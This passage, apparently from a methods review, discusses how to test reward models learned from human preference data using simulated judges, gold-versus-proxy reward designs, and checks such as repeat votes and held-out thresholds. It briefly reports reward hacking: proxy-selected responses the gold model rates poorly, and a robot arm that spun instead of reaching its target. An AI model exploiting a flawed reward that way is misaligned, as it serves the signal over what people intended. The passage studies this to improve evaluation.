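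A more informative test gradually increases the violation of an assumption to find the point where the new model loses its advantage. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) does this with preference cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, raising their strength from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. Cycles can seriously distort a fitted reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example where direct comparisons favour one of two groups of responses on average, but a Bradley–Terry model gives that group the lower average reward, even with unlimited data.

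Four other violations seem especially relevant to models that estimate r and s.

**Heavy-tailed noise.** Real judges sometimes misread a response or click carelessly. A simulation could give each vote a 10% chance of coming from utilities with ten times the usual spread. A Gaussian model that ignores this would underestimate large gaps most:

| True gap, in combined spreads | Share for the better response | Gap implied by that share |
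|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67.4% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 81.1% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 93.7% | 1.53 |
| 3 | 96.1% | 1.76 |

A model with free spreads might fit this pattern by making the best and worst responses look more divisive than they are. Careless voting isn't always a problem, though. When Knox and colleagues added a constant chance of a random answer to their models, it didn't improve predictions of the human choices.

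The joke design described earlier uses a new judge for every vote, but real annotators usually judge many pairs. Suppose half of all people always prefer answers with jokes and the other half never do. If 20 annotators each vote on the same 500 pairs, the share of votes for jokes has a standard error of 11 percentage points. Treating the 10,000 votes as independent would understate this as 0.5 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices can't identify such hidden types of annotator, and that researchers need rankings of at least three responses to do so.

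Two similar answers are likely to please or annoy the same people, so their utilities are correlated. If the gap between their mean utilities is 1, both spreads are 1 and the correlation is 0.5, the better answer wins 84% of votes. A model given the correct gap but assuming independence would estimate each spread as 0.71 instead of 1. Since some pairs of answers are more alike than others, a good simulation would let the correlation vary with similarity.

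More grades can't correct a consistent bias, such as overrating long answers. If graders overrate one of two equally good responses by 0.5, and both spreads are known to be 1, about 13 votes on the pair would estimate the gap as accurately as an unlimited number of grades. A study of anchor labels should therefore increase the bias until votes alone do better. Response times need the same kind of test, since they can make estimates less accurate if the model of timing is wrong.

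### Real text with simulated judges

Partly synthetic designs use real prompts and responses but treat the scores of a fixed reward model, called the "gold" model, as the truth. Researchers convert these scores into preferences and train new "proxy" models on those preferences. Since the gold model can score any text, researchers can compare it with a proxy on responses that no person has judged.

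*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) used an existing reward model as the "gold" model to score 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, about 10 million scores in total and far more than people could realistically provide. The paper trained proxy reward models on the gold model's preferences, either without errors or with 25% random label noise, and used the proxies to pick the best of many responses. Picking responses that the proxy scored highly but the gold model didn't was a bigger problem when the labels were noisy or there was less training data.

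An easier design reuses existing scores. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats ratings from three public datasets as the true scores, splits them into high and low at the mean, and flips some of the training labels. This keeps the original text and ratings, but it provides no true scores for new responses. If every response has the same chance of a flip, the added noise also creates no differences in disagreement for a model of s to recover.

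Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, show that a more accurate judge can be worse for training chatbots. They trained a gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge, on pairs of human-written stories, using Reddit votes to decide which story was better. Smaller judges then learned from its verdicts. Judges that reasoned before answering matched the gold model more often on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train chatbots to write stories, those that answered immediately produced chatbots with higher peak ratings from the gold model in seven of eight matched settings.

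Whether people would agree depends on how well the gold model represents them. It matched the Reddit ordering for 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but nobody knows how well it matches people's views of the chatbots' later stories. Raychev and colleagues warn that their ranking depends on this gold model, and a limited follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The gold model and the smaller judges also belong to the same model family, Qwen3. If models in one family make similar mistakes, the gold model may be easier for the smaller judges to imitate than people would be, which would be a milder form of the inverse crime.

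Agreement with people can be lower still. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), a language model's labels matched the original human labels 68% of the time on real prompts and responses. The mismatches weren't necessarily the model's errors, because people also disagree with one another. A study of reward variance needs to reproduce that disagreement, but most gold models contain no information about it, and neither do the judges behind the anchor labels. The researcher therefore has to invent s. Several gold models could act as a panel, but their disagreement may look nothing like that between people.

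### Checks on human data

Ordinary preference data doesn't include the true values of r and s, so researchers can't check their estimates against them. They can still test in several ways whether the fitted model makes sense, but higher accuracy in predicting votes, as in the anchor study's real-data results, is not enough to show that it does.

One useful check is to ask the same judges about the same pairs again, after enough time that they don't simply remember their answers. If A wins 76% of votes and each vote is an independent draw, a judge will repeat an earlier choice 64% of the time, exactly as often as two different judges agree. A higher rate means that judges differ consistently. For an evenly split pair with normal utilities, the chance of repeating a choice is

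½ + arcsin(κ) / π

where κ is the share of the variance in utility differences that comes from lasting differences between people. A repeat rate of 75% gives κ = 0.71. A developer would want to know this, because offering different answers to different users makes sense if they have stable tastes but not if everyone is simply inconsistent.

Researchers can also hold out one kind of judgement. For example, they can estimate r and s from grades at two thresholds, then predict how many people will say the response exceeds a third threshold. In the earlier Pell Grant example, where opinion is split into two camps, thresholds at 0 and 0.5 gave r = −1.03 and s = 1.81. Those estimates predict that 38% of users would value the response above −0.5, but the true figure is 92%. The estimates fitted the two original percentages perfectly, so the error shows up only at the third threshold. Similarly,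 researchers can test a model fitted to pairs on choices among three responses.

The held-out text should differ from the training text too. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained a reward model on 52,326 simulated preferences about a robot arm. It predicted 96.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but an arm trained on its rewards reached the target 10% of the time, against 83% with the true rewards. The arm had learned to spin rapidly instead. For a chatbot, an equivalent check is to have people judge responses it writes after training, because it may have learned to write text that the reward model overrates.

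Simulation remains useful if it copies the size and structure of the real dataset. Putkonen, Nioche and colleagues (2022), in *How Suitable Is Your Naturalistic Dataset for Theory-based User Modeling?*, did this with records from 510 players of a video game. They replaced the players' actual choices with simulated ones, using 100 combinations of parameters. They considered a player's decisions informative enough if the correlation between true and recovered parameters exceeded 0.7. For one of the two models tested, only 6% of players met that standard, although fitting the model would still have produced an estimate for every player.

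A researcher would keep the real prompts, pairs, number of votes and record of who judged what, and replace only the votes with simulated ones. The simulated r and s should cover the range found in the real data, and some simulations should use equal values of s. If the model estimates large differences in s in those simulations, similar differences in its fit to the real votes are little evidence that s really varies.

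The researcher should then compare the simulated votes with the real ones. Wilson and Collins describe a case in which a model that only repeated past choices fitted the data better than one that responded to wins and losses. When simulated, the repeating model couldn't switch after the good option turned bad, although the learner that produced the data could. Researchers should similarly test whether reward models reproduce patterns that the training loss doesn't measure directly. For example, two annotators who agree on one pair may be unusually likely to agree on the next. A model that samples a new judge for every vote won't reproduce that pattern.
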